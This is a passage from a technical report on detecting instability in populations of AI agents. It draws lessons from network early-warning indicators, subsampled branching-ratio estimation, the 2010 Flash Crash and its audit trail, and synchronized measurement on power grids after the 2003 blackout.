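A handful of well-chosen nodes did almost as well as the whole network on two of the three indicators. Kendall's τ, which measures how steadily an indicator rises, was 0.76 for both indicators with the best nodes, against 0.87 and 0.89 with all nodes. The typical alarm with the best nodes also came early, at 63% of the critical coupling for the variance of phases and 70% for average synchrony.

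The variance of synchrony worked in every run when all nodes were observed, but it is useless with only four. The likely reason is that the synchrony of four unrelated phases already varies widely by chance, with a mean of about 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves little room for the variance to rise further.

Kato and Masuda found the best nodes by recording every node at 90% of the critical coupling and ranking them, then monitored the top few in fresh simulations. An operator who could do that would already have access to every node and would have to know roughly how near the transition was. Ranking the nodes at half the critical coupling gave worse results than choosing those with the most links. How much a poor choice of nodes matters depends heavily on the indicator. With the variance of phases, random nodes still gave an alarm in 82% of runs, and in 94% when Kato and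 Masuda doubled their number.

Nobody knows yet how many of these alarms would have been false, because *K* rose to the transition in every simulation, leaving no safe runs in which to count false alarms. Kato and Masuda also held *K* fixed while they recorded each value, but *K* wouldn't stay fixed in a live system.

Ecologists have also looked for good monitoring points using maps of which species interact. In *Structure-based identification of sensor species for anticipating critical transitions*, Aparicio, Velasco-Hernández and colleagues (2021) derived minimum sets of sensor species from such maps and tested them on networks of plants with their pollinators and seed dispersers. Species that were more likely to be sensors tended to signal a transition earlier. For agents, the equivalent would be a map of which agent calls which, and firms might be reluctant to share it.

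When the network's structure is unknown, fluctuations give some guidance on which nodes to watch. MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2022), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, studied simulated networks whose nodes tip in several stages. Choosing nodes with the help of their standard deviations worked about as well as choosing them from the known structure, while choosing them from correlations worked less well. Ghadami, Chen and Epureanu (2020), in *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts*, used natural fluctuations and responses to small disturbances to estimate the direction in which a system recovers most slowly, then ranked the parts of the system by how well they reveal it.

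In the two-supplier market at *c* = 0.9, the sum of the prices has 19 times the variance of the gap, so a search for the combination with the largest variance would correctly find the sum. But this search could go wrong, since a combination may also vary a lot just because something keeps disturbing it. Searching for the combination that recovers most slowly is safer, but it still requires recording all the candidates first.

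### Estimating a branching ratio from 1% of the events

For cascades, partial recording causes a different error, which can be corrected. Let *A*ₜ be the number of events, such as tool calls, in time step *t*. If, on average, each event triggers *m* events in the next step and *h* more arrive from outside, the expected number in the next step is *mA*ₜ + *h*. The branching ratio *m* is the slope of a line fitted to a plot of each count against the previous one.

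That slope is far too low when the analyst sees only a small share of events. Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, simulated a network with a true ratio of 0.9. Recording 10% of the units gave an estimate of 0.312, and recording 1% gave 0.047. A population close to instability would look as if its members hardly reacted to one another. A longer record doesn't help, because the error comes from observing only some of the units.

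A small sample adds noise because the recorded count varies with which events happened to fall into the sample, as well as with the true count. This noise is independent from one step to the next, so it weakens the correlation between successive counts. In the terms of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's equation, it is a stable component added by the recording.

Wilting and Priesemann's correction compares counts several steps apart. The slope between counts *k* steps apart is *mᵏ* with complete data and *b* × *mᵏ* with a sample, where the unknown factor *b* is the same for every *k*. In the table, the one-step values for the samples come from Wilting and Priesemann's simulations, and the others follow from the formula.

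| Share recorded | 1 step apart | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 10% | 0.312 | 0.281 | 0.253 |
| 1% | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.038 |

Every row falls by about a tenth per step, which gives the ratio of 0.9. The analyst doesn't need to know the population's size or what share of it the sample covers.

The method has passed some tests on real data. German doctors report almost all measles cases, and the simple and corrected estimates agreed on those data. When Wilting and Priesemann deleted cases at random, the simple estimate fell and the corrected one stayed the same. In recordings of 50 neurons from a cat's visual cortex, the simple estimate was 0.271 and the corrected one 0.984.

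Strey's warning about fitting a curve to many lags also applies here, and Wilting and Priesemann found that standard methods understate the error. They instead simulate many copies of the fitted process and estimate the error from the spread among them. The precision depends mainly on how many time steps contain any recorded event, so a sample that captures few events needs a long record. Their simulations ran for up to ten million steps, which would be more than 11 days at 100 milliseconds a step.

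For agents, the assumptions matter more than the arithmetic:

- **Constant sampling.** Keeping a random 1% of calls is fine, and so is keeping all calls from a random 1% of agents. A logger that saves more when errors occur violates the assumption.
- **A representative sample.** One operator's fleet isn't a random sample. Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, call this kind of recording window sampling. In a simulated sandpile it produced peaks in the distribution of cascade sizes, at multiples of the window's own size, that did not exist in the full system.
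- **Steady input.** A jump or a slow rise in outside demand usually makes the ratio look too high. Wilting and Priesemann test for this, and their checks excluded 70 of 194 countries' measles records. Later versions of the method can handle regular cycles, according to Levina and colleagues.
- **A suitable time step.** The estimate depends on the step length. A process with a ratio of 0.81 per step has a ratio of 0.9 if the steps are half as long. It equals the number of events that one event triggers only if a step lasts about as long as one reaction. Neurons pass on signals in about 4 milliseconds, but an agent may answer in half a second or after an hour.

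The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. The Hawkes process avoids it by modelling the delays explicitly, as analysts do with trades in electronic markets, but it then requires another way to handle the missing events.

### What to record from agents

The researchers cited in this section tested their methods on simulations, ecosystems, diseases and neurons. For AI agents, the closest to a tested observable is Eziz's retrospective count of replies on Moltbook. It is therefore conjecture that any of the five candidates below would warn of instability in agent populations, though some have more support than others.

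| Observable | Why it might give a warning | What could hide or imitate the signal | Support so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call rate | Calls that trigger calls raise the branching ratio | Daily cycles, new customers | Method tested on infections and neurons |
| Queue length | Queues recover slowly near full capacity | Extra servers added automatically | Queueing theory |
| Retries | Failed calls create more calls | Limits on retries | Simple arithmetic |
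| Similarity of messages | Agents begin to act alike | Many agents run on the same model | Loose analogy with synchronized oscillators |
| Load on shared tools | It adds up what many agents do together | Load from everyone else | Follows from the two-supplier example |

Queue length has the best theoretical support. A textbook queue with random arrivals and one server that needs one second per request has a relaxation time of about 12 seconds at 50% load, 6 minutes at 90%, and 11 hours at 99%. Over the same loads, the average number of requests in the system rises from 1 to 9 to 99, so the plain average might be enough warning, much as mean temperature was the best indicator in the beehives. Estimating the variance at 99% load from 100 relaxation times would take 46 days.

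Retries are useful to watch because a log may record which call caused which. If every failed call leads to one retry, the branching ratio equals the failure rate and stays below 1 as long as some calls succeed. If the agent and its supervising program each send a retry, the ratio is twice the failure rate and passes 1 when more than half of the calls fail.

Message similarity is the weakest candidate to watch. An analyst could measure it among a few monitored agents, but Kato and Masuda's results suggest that its fluctuations would then be useless and only its average level might help.

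Load on a shared tool is a good measure to watch if the whole population becomes less stable together, because changes the agents share add up in the total. It can fail to reveal instability confined to a small group. Suppose 10,000 agents contribute equally and independently to the load, and 100 of them start reacting to one another until the variance of their combined load has risen tenfold. The variance of the total load then rises by only 9%.

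An operator could test all five in a closed environment, where it can record every agent and increase the load until the population fails. This test would also supply the one complete recording that Kato and Masuda's selection method requires. The choice of agents made from that recording would apply to the live system only if that system weakened in the same direction.

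## Electronic markets: counting by events instead of seconds

Electronic markets already have most features of an agent ecosystem. Competing firms run programs that react to one another within milliseconds, and the exchanges log every order and trade. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash shows which records of such a system are useful and how long it can take to assemble them.

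### The Flash Crash to the second

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:30 | Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market are worth $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion in the morning |
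| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41–14:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price drops another 1.7% |
| 14:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
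| 14:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 15:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Its own sales counted toward that volume, creating a feedback loop with a branching ratio of 0.09 on its own. For every 100 contracts traded in one minute, the program sold 9 in the next, and those 9 led to fewer than one more. But high-frequency traders, who hold few contracts at a time, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

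Volume was misleading because it soared while real buyers were disappearing. Market depth, the stock of waiting buy orders, was more informative. It had already fallen by 55% before the program started, and it fell to $58 million just before the pause. However, one day's data can't show how often depth halves without a crash.

Comparing each fast trader with its own past would not have helped either. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues used futures records that distinguish types of trader, and found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the previous three days. The change was in the balance between long-term sellers and buyers.

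The regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the flash crash and the full account after 147. According to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010), for the first report alone they analysed trades in 19 billion shares, and each exchange's best quotes in over 7,800 securities for every millisecond of the day. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explained that the formats and procedures for collecting such data were not standardized or fully automated. Thomases adds in *A Step in the Right Direction* that dozens of regulators had to combine separate audit trails that did not match and were sometimes wrong. In May the regulators were still investigating whether the futures market had led the share market or the reverse. Answering that question requires comparable timestamps from both markets.

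### Crashes shorter than a second

Much shorter crashes are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the preprint of work published in 2013, Johnson and colleagues describe crashes that last less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes that last less than 950. A person needs about a second to notice a cue and react. Johnson and colleagues conclude that at this time scale the market changes abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone.

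A brief crash leaves no trace in a record with one price a minute if the price recovers before the next reading. Even a complete list of prices doesn't reveal the cause. An intermarket sweep order, for instance, lets a trader take all the buy orders on an exchange down to a chosen price at once. The regulators' preliminary report gives the example of a 7,000-share order that uses up the bids at $10.00, $9.99 and $9.97. The price record shows a rapid fall, but not that it came from a single decision by one trader.

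*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the short crashes largely to sweep orders and to the division of US trading among many exchanges. It also cites research finding that sweep orders made up 32% of the volume in the Flash Crash but contributed more than half of the price variance. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) compares such events in 2007/08, 2014 and 2021, and names human traders as another possible origin.

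To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs to know which trades came from the same order and who placed it. The same is true of AI agents. A burst of 1,000 tool calls could come from 1,000 agents reacting to one another or from one agent working through a long plan.

### The same 1,000 trades on two clocks

Judging by the high-frequency traders' reported share, about 420,000 E-mini contracts traded during the four minutes of the steepest fall before 14:45, or about 1,750 a second. In the 14 seconds before the pause, the rate was about 3,900 a second. An analyst can sample such a market in clock time, say every ten seconds, or in event time, say every 50,000 contracts. Sampling every 50,000 contracts would have produced a measurement about every 29 seconds during the four-minute fall and about every 13 seconds just before the pause.

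A small example shows how the choice affects the indicators. Suppose 1,000 trades of one contract each take place in 100 seconds, 200 in the first half and 800 in the second. Each trade pushes the price randomly up or down by one cent, and each also corrects 1% of the price's distance from its normal level. The relaxation time is then 100 trades throughout, and nothing about the traders' behaviour changes except their speed. The linear model from the climate studies gives these expected values:

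| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampled every 10 seconds** | | |
| Trades between measurements | 40 | 160 |
| Variance of the price | 50 | 50 |
| Variance of the change between measurements | 33 | 80 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation of the price | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| **Sampled every 100 trades** | | |
| Trades between measurements | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of the price | 50 | 50 |
| Variance of the change between measurements | 63 | 63 |
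| Lag-1 autocorrelation of the price | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In clock time, the variance of price changes more than doubles and the autocorrelation falls. The rise in variance looks like a warning and the fall in autocorrelation looks like the opposite, but every indicator stays constant in event time.

Event time is a poor choice if recovery depends on clock time. Suppose the price recovers with a relaxation time of 10 seconds, regardless of the number of trades. A hundred trades take 25 seconds in the first half and about 6 in the second, so the autocorrelation at a lag of 100 trades would rise from 0.08 to 0.54, a false alarm caused only by busier trading. An agent that retries after every failed call follows event time, while one that checks its stock every hour follows clock time. To compute both versions, the analyst needs a log of the exact time of each event, not just totals per minute.

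Coarse intervals can also remove a warning altogether. In *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions in time series data*, Wen, Ciamarra and Cheong (2018) sampled detailed exchange-rate records for two currency pairs at longer and longer intervals. They counted a warning only when variance, autocorrelation and slow fluctuations rose together, and found reliable warnings only when the interval was shorter than the transition.

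### Why correlations vanish at short intervals

An analyst might also correlate agents' records to look for agents that begin to act alike. In markets, the correlation between two share prices shrinks as the sampling interval gets shorter. This is the Epps effect, which the economist Thomas Epps described in 1979.

The main reason is that the two shares don't trade at the same moments. Suppose both follow exactly the same hidden price, but each trades at random times, once a second on average. A piece of news appears in the first record when that share next trades and in the second some time later. If the interval is short, the two price changes often land in different intervals and look unrelated. If *x* is the average number of trades in each share per interval, the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by

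1 − (1 − e^(−*x*))/*x*

If the true correlation were 1, the analyst would measure 0.05 at intervals of a tenth of a second, 0.37 at one second, 0.90 at ten seconds and 0.99 at 100 seconds.

Busier trading raises the measured correlation for the same reason. If both shares go from one trade a second to ten, the correlation measured at one-second intervals rises from 0.37 to 0.90, even though the underlying prices were perfectly correlated throughout. Someone monitoring AI agents could similarly mistake an increase in traffic for herding. One remedy is to lengthen the interval until each agent acts many times within it, but this delays the result.

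Unsynchronized clocks also lower the measured correlation between price records. Suppose two firms' records are identical except that their clocks differ by 50 milliseconds. When price changes are measured over 100-millisecond intervals, the two firms' intervals overlap by only half, and the correlation drops to 0.5. At intervals of 50 milliseconds or less, the correlation disappears. The clock difference can also make a reaction appear to happen before its cause.

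### VPIN, a warning computed in event time

The best-known attempt at a warning signal for electronic markets is VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, proposed by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara. It is based on the risk that market makers, the firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell, will lose money to better-informed traders. If informed traders all sell, market makers accumulate contracts that are about to lose value, and they may withdraw. One-sided trading could therefore come before a loss of market depth.

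The calculation has four steps:

1. **Form the buckets.** Divide the trades into buckets of equal volume. Easley and colleagues suggest one fiftieth of a day's volume, according to *Optimal Execution with Dynamic Order Flow Imbalance* (2014).
2. **Separate buying from selling.** For each bucket, estimate how much volume came from traders who set out to buy and how much from those who set out to sell.
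3. **Measure the imbalance.** Take the difference between the two, ignore its sign and divide it by the bucket's volume.
4. **Average.** VPIN is the mean imbalance over the latest buckets, usually 50.

For example, take five buckets of 1,000 contracts with 500, 550, 480, 300 and 150 bought. The amounts sold are 500, 450, 520, 700 and 850, so the imbalances are 0, 0.10, 0.04, 0.40 and 0.70. Their average, about 0.25, is the VPIN. With 50 buckets, VPIN moves slowly. Replacing a bucket that has an imbalance of 0.2 with a completely one-sided bucket raises it by only 0.016.

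The standard US database of trades doesn't record whether the buyer or the seller initiated each one, as *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) explains. The second step, bulk volume classification, works around this by estimating the split from the price change over a short period, usually a minute. If the price hasn't changed, it counts half the volume as buyer-initiated. If the price has risen by one standard deviation, it counts 84% as buyer-initiated.

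Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN rose before the Flash Crash. Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) found that it peaked after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-term volatility. The paper also concluded that most of VPIN's predictive power was a mechanical result of trading intensity. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes that Easley and colleagues dispute this conclusion. *ForesightFlow* (2026), by contrast, credits volume buckets with making VPIN more robust to changes in trading intensity.

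VPIN can rise simply because people trade more. Suppose price changes from minute to minute are independent and normally distributed with a constant spread, and nobody is better informed than anyone else. On a normal day a bucket takes about eight minutes to fill. The guesses about who initiated the trades in those minutes partly cancel out, and the average imbalance is 0.16. At four times normal volume, a bucket holds only two minutes of trading and the average rises to 0.33. At eight times, it holds one minute and the average reaches 0.50, about triple the normal level. This calculation doesn't settle how much of VPIN's record the effect explains, but anyone who adapts the measure to AI agents should log who initiated each exchange instead of guessing.

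The bucket size also matters, and *An Empirical Analysis on Financial Markets* (2023) notes that no universal method exists for choosing it. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* compares a related measure with the value that randomized data would give, which is a sensible safeguard. It also treats its measure as an upper bound, because a large order split into many small ones looks one-sided even when the trader has no special information.

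### Fitting a branching ratio to timestamps

VPIN doesn't measure whether trades trigger more trades. The Hawkes process does, and it requires the time of each event. To fit it, the analyst searches for the background rate and the triggering function that maximize the log-likelihood

Σ log λ(*tᵢ*) − ∫ λ(*t*) d*t*

where λ(*t*) is the event rate that the model predicts at time *t*. The first term is large if the model predicts high rates at the moments when events occurred. The second subtracts for high rates at all other times too, so a model can't score well by predicting constant activity.

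Filimonov and Sornette, in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), fitted the model to US market data from 1998 to 2010, in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes that moved forward five minutes at a time. The background rate followed the usual daily pattern, high at the start and end of trading, while the branching ratio stayed roughly constant over the day, so the model had apparently separated outside activity from triggering. The ratio rose over the years, which Filimonov and Sornette linked to automated trading and a greater risk of flash crashes.

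Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, allowed for triggering that fades much more slowly. They found a ratio close to 1 in every period they studied, before and after the spread of fast trading. They interpreted this to mean that markets had always been close to critical and that only the speed of the reactions had changed. Estimates based on a 30-minute window underestimate the ratio because they count reactions that take an hour as background.

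Longer windows have the opposite problem. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) offers a shortcut that needs only the mean and variance of event counts in equal windows:

*n* ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

If events are independent, the variance equals the mean and the ratio is 0. Triggering raises the variance, but so does a changing background rate. Suppose independent events arrive at 80 a minute for long spells and at 120 a minute for equally long ones. The true branching ratio is 0, but the shortcut gives:

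| Window | Mean count | Variance | Apparent branching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 41,000 | 0.84 |
| 100 minutes | 10,000 | 4,010,000 | 0.95 |

Filimonov and Sornette's later paper, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showed that the likelihood fit has the same weakness. Independent events whose rate changed from time to time produced estimates close to 1. The paper also raised the same concern about poor timestamps. If an exchange records times only to the second, ten trades within one second appear as a simultaneous burst, which the model fits as extremely fast triggering. Spreading the trades randomly over the second removes the false bursts, but it also removes any real reaction that took less than a second.

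Agent logs would contain similar false bursts if a logger sent events in batches, all stamped with the time of sending.

When only totals are available, some indicators remain more reliable than others. Brett and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, simulated diseases approaching large outbreaks and reduced the cases to periodic, incomplete counts. The mean and variance still gave a good warning unless the reporting errors were very uneven. Autocorrelation also required a counting period longer than the typical delay between one case and the cases it causes. For agents that answer one another in half a second, autocorrelation might work with counts per second but fail with counts per tenth of a second.

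### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Less than three weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed a single record of every order in US shares and options, across all exchanges and brokers. The resulting rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), covers each step of an order, from its origin, through any routing and changes, to its cancellation or execution. For each step, the record contains the time, the price and size, an identifier for the customer, and the firms that sent and received the order. Linking these records could show whether a burst of trades came from one sweep order or from many traders.

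The SEC wanted the data in real time, but after the industry objected, it settled for 8 a.m. on the next trading day. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, argued that real-time data would be less reliable than corrected data, according to WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?*. In the same article, market analyst Stephen Elston claimed that real-time monitoring on 6 May would have given more than a minute's warning before the worst of the crash in some stocks. He had studied a crash whose outcome he already knew, and the article gives no count of false alarms.

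Even the next morning's record is incomplete, because a computer still has to link the steps of each order. Brady (2025) reports in *Declawing The CAT* that a preliminary version used to be due on the evening after the trading day. To save money, the SEC now requires that version only when a regulator asks for it. Otherwise, only the final version is required, five trading days after the trades.

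The exchanges reported the system fully implemented in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the 2016 plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year at a cost of $55.8 million. The system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. This budget works out to about $1.60 per million events, less than half the planned $3.80, so the overrun is due entirely to the growth in volume.

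Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. A March 2026 amendment lets the operators delete all data older than three years (Newsfile, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs*, 2026). For privacy reasons, the SEC has also removed names, addresses and other personal details, so regulators have to consult older systems to find out who is behind an account.

The legal basis of the Consolidated Audit Trail is changing too. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its funding plan as "arbitrary and capricious", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the system's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.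 On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the system, repeal the 2012 rule and pay its own costs from money granted by Congress, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Firms would report substantially the same data as before. The proposal keeps the existing rules on synchronized clocks and extends some of them to the exchanges for the first time, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

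The audit trail still excludes futures, so if another crash began in the E-mini, investigators would again have to match records from two markets under two regulators.

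## The power grid: synchronized measurement after the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Like the regulators after the Flash Crash, the investigators had to work from records that each company kept separately, using clocks that were not synchronized. North American utilities have since fitted their substations with instruments that take the time from satellites, and now send the readings to shared regional centres.

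### Two hours without alarms

The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. The timeline comes from the task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | Bad data disable a program that the regional coordinator, MISO, uses to estimate the state of the grid; it is not fully back until 16:04 |
| 13:31 | A generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
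| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that has briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm or log entry for it |
| 15:05, 15:32, 15:41 | Three high-voltage lines sag into trees and disconnect |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line disconnects |
| 16:10–16:13 | The failure spreads across the Northeast |

FirstEnergy's operators relied on a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects a reading from each sensor every few seconds. Operators cannot watch hundreds of lines at once, so they depend on alarms to know where to look. The alarms failed at 14:14 without the operators knowing, although readings still reached the control room. A simple protection is for the alarm system to send a test signal at regular intervals, and for a second system to raise an alarm when the signal stops.

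The failure progressed slowly for almost two hours, long enough for people to phone one another and disconnect some customers on purpose, and then rapidly for about seven minutes.

The task force recommended requiring time-synchronized data recorders, because its investigators had spent so much effort putting thousands of separate records in order. It also asked for better real-time tools for operators. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Synchrophasor Technologies for a Better Grid* suggests that shared real-time information might have contained the problem in Ohio. That is plausible for FirstEnergy's neighbours, who could have acted on the information, but better sensors would have changed little in FirstEnergy's own control room if they had fed the same failed alarm software.

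### Why the clocks have to agree

The voltage on a power line is a wave that repeats 60 times a second in North America and 50 times a second in Europe:

*v*(*t*) = √2 *V* cos(2π*ft* + θ)

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) samples this wave and computes the wave's magnitude *V* and angle θ, which is how far it is ahead of or behind a reference wave. It does the same for the current. The magnitude and angle together are called a phasor, and a phasor with a satellite time stamp is a synchrophasor.

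Angles from two stations are comparable only if both stations measure at the same instant. A full cycle of 360° takes 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz, so a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 21.6°, and an error of one microsecond shifts it by 0.02°. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) use GPS timing signals to keep their clocks accurate to about a microsecond, according to the *Synchrophasor Technology Fact Sheet* from the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), a collaboration between industry and government.

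The difference between two angles reveals how hard the line between two regions is working. On a line with little resistance, the power flow is

*P* = *P*ₘₐₓ sin δ

where δ is the difference in angle. At 90° the flow reaches its maximum, and no stable angle exists for a larger one. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, the same kind of tipping point as in the flattening bowl. In the simplest model of two regions under constant random disturbances, the variance of the angle difference is proportional to 1/cos δ:

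| Flow, as a share of the maximum | Angle difference | Variance of the angle difference, relative to an unloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30° | 1.2 |
| 90% | 64° | 2.3 |
| 99% | 82° | 7.1 |

Frequency is easier to record than the angle because it doesn't need such precise clocks, but it would give no warning here. Frequency measures how fast the angle changes, and its variance stays the same right up to the tipping point, as the variance of the speed does in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model with inertia. The table shows why the angle is worth measuring, but it can't supply alarm thresholds, because real grids have many regions and automatic controls.

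### What a reading every four seconds misses

A PMU typically delivers 30 to 60 records a second, while SCADA often delivers one every four to six seconds. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Summary of the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI) Activity Area* compares PMU and SCADA records of the same disturbance. In the four-second SCADA data, the frequency never fell below 60.00 Hz, and only two units registered a change, which looked like noise. The PMUs recorded a drop to 59.91 Hz, followed by about seven seconds of oscillation. Over seven seconds, SCADA takes one or two readings at four-second intervals, while a PMU takes about 210 at 30 a second.

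Slow sampling can also turn a fast oscillation into a slow one that doesn't exist. This is called aliasing. Suppose the power on a line swings up and down at 0.6 Hz, once every 1.67 seconds, and SCADA reads it every four seconds:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles completed at 0.6 Hz | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 12 |
| Reading | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 |
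| Cycles completed at 0.1 Hz | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |

If readings are taken every four seconds, a 0.6 Hz swing completes 2.4 cycles between them. Only the fraction of a cycle affects the reading, so a 0.1 Hz swing, which completes 0.4 cycles, produces the same values. An engineer with this record would look for an oscillation that repeats every ten seconds. A 0.5 Hz swing would complete two full cycles between readings and look like a constant. To avoid this error, called aliasing, the interval has to be shorter than half a cycle, which is 0.83 seconds for a 0.6 Hz swing.

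The table preserves the variance because the readings still cover the full range of the swing. Averaging each record over four seconds would remove most of it, shrinking the swing to 13% of its size. An agent that repeats a failed call every 1.67 seconds would produce the same two problems, so anyone who collects telemetry from agents needs to know whether a logged value is a snapshot or an average.

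### From four substations to 1,700 units

The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, installed PMUs at four substations in the early 1990s (Kosterev, *Synchrophasor Technology at BPA*, 2019). The PMUs stored data locally, and engineers used it to analyse two large outages in 1996. In the second outage, growing oscillations began on the lines between Oregon and California about 90 seconds before protective equipment disconnected those lines, leaving 7.5 million customers without power.

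NASPI counts only 200 networked units in North America in 2009, all research-grade. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New technology can improve electric power system efficiency and reliability* (2012) reports about 500 by March 2012. By October 2014 there were almost 1,700, and NASPI said they covered nearly 100% of the main transmission system. The 2014 count is twelve years old, so today's total is probably much higher.

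The rapid growth came from public money. The federal government granted $165 million for most of these units under the Recovery Act, the 2009 economic stimulus, and industry matched it. The Energy Department's case study describes ten of the projects, with 57 utilities and grid operators, about 850 units and a total budget of more than $300 million, or roughly $350,000 per unit including networks, software and training. The measuring device is often just an option on standard equipment, and the Energy Information Administration names communications as the larger cost. NASPI's manager, Alison Silverstein, said the grants had at least halved a deployment that would have taken more than ten years.

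The data travel in stages:

1. **At the substation**, a PMU computes the phasors and stamps them with the time.
2. **At the utility**, a computer called a phasor data concentrator rejects bad data and groups records that have the same time stamp.
3. **At the regional hub**, a larger concentrator combines the streams from several utilities, archives them and passes them to displays and alarm programs.

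Data have to be time-stamped where they are measured. BPA's SCADA data are time-stamped only when they reach the control centre, so they lag behind the PMU data by at least two seconds. Kosterev describes software that shifts the SCADA data back in time before the two are compared.

At 30 records a second, 1,700 units produce about 4.4 billion records a day. Collecting the records was easier than interpreting them. While the projects were under way, Silverstein said the industry had good displays but still had to work out how to use them to run the grid better. Silverstein also said researchers needed the data to establish what normal operation looks like. In 2012 the Energy Department listed this missing baseline as an open issue, along with data quality and availability. *Instability Detection Technologies*, published in February 2026 by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators,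 still lists data exchange standards, time synchronization and live detection of oscillations as research needs.

### Did the investigations get faster?

On 8 September 2011, an 11-minute disturbance left 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico. The clearest claim that phasor measurement units (PMUs) helped comes from the Energy Information Administration, which wrote that, largely because of PMU data, the investigation was moving much more quickly than the 2003 one, which had taken many person-years.

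The report dates don't support this. The 2003 task force submitted its final report 230 days after the blackout. The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012) came out 232 days after the event. FERC is the federal energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards for the grid.

Synchronized measurement may have reduced the labour needed to investigate a blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) thanks more than 100 additional volunteers, while the inquiry into the 2011 blackout had just over 30 senior technical staff, plus contractors and outside experts (NERC, 2012). But the 2011 blackout was also much smaller, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to phasor measurement units (PMUs). Synchronized measurements show the order of events, but investigators still have to ask people why they acted as they did. FERC (2012) reports about 500 data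 requests, as well as site visits, meetings and depositions.

Live use is more convincing, though it covers narrower tasks. BPA runs a program that detects sudden drops in frequency, finds the unit where the frequency fell fastest and notifies engineers of the likely location. Southern California Edison uses PMU data to trigger some automatic protection. The control centre of Red Eléctrica, Spain's transmission operator, has algorithms that find oscillations in PMU data. These applications detect a disturbance that has already begun, and none of them forecasts a loss of stability from rising variance or autocorrelation.

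### Iberia, 28 April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after 12:30 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E set up an expert panel, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a 472-page final report in March 2026. The table combines the accounts in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

| Spanish time | Event |
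|---|---|
| From about 9:00 | Voltage in Spain becomes more variable |
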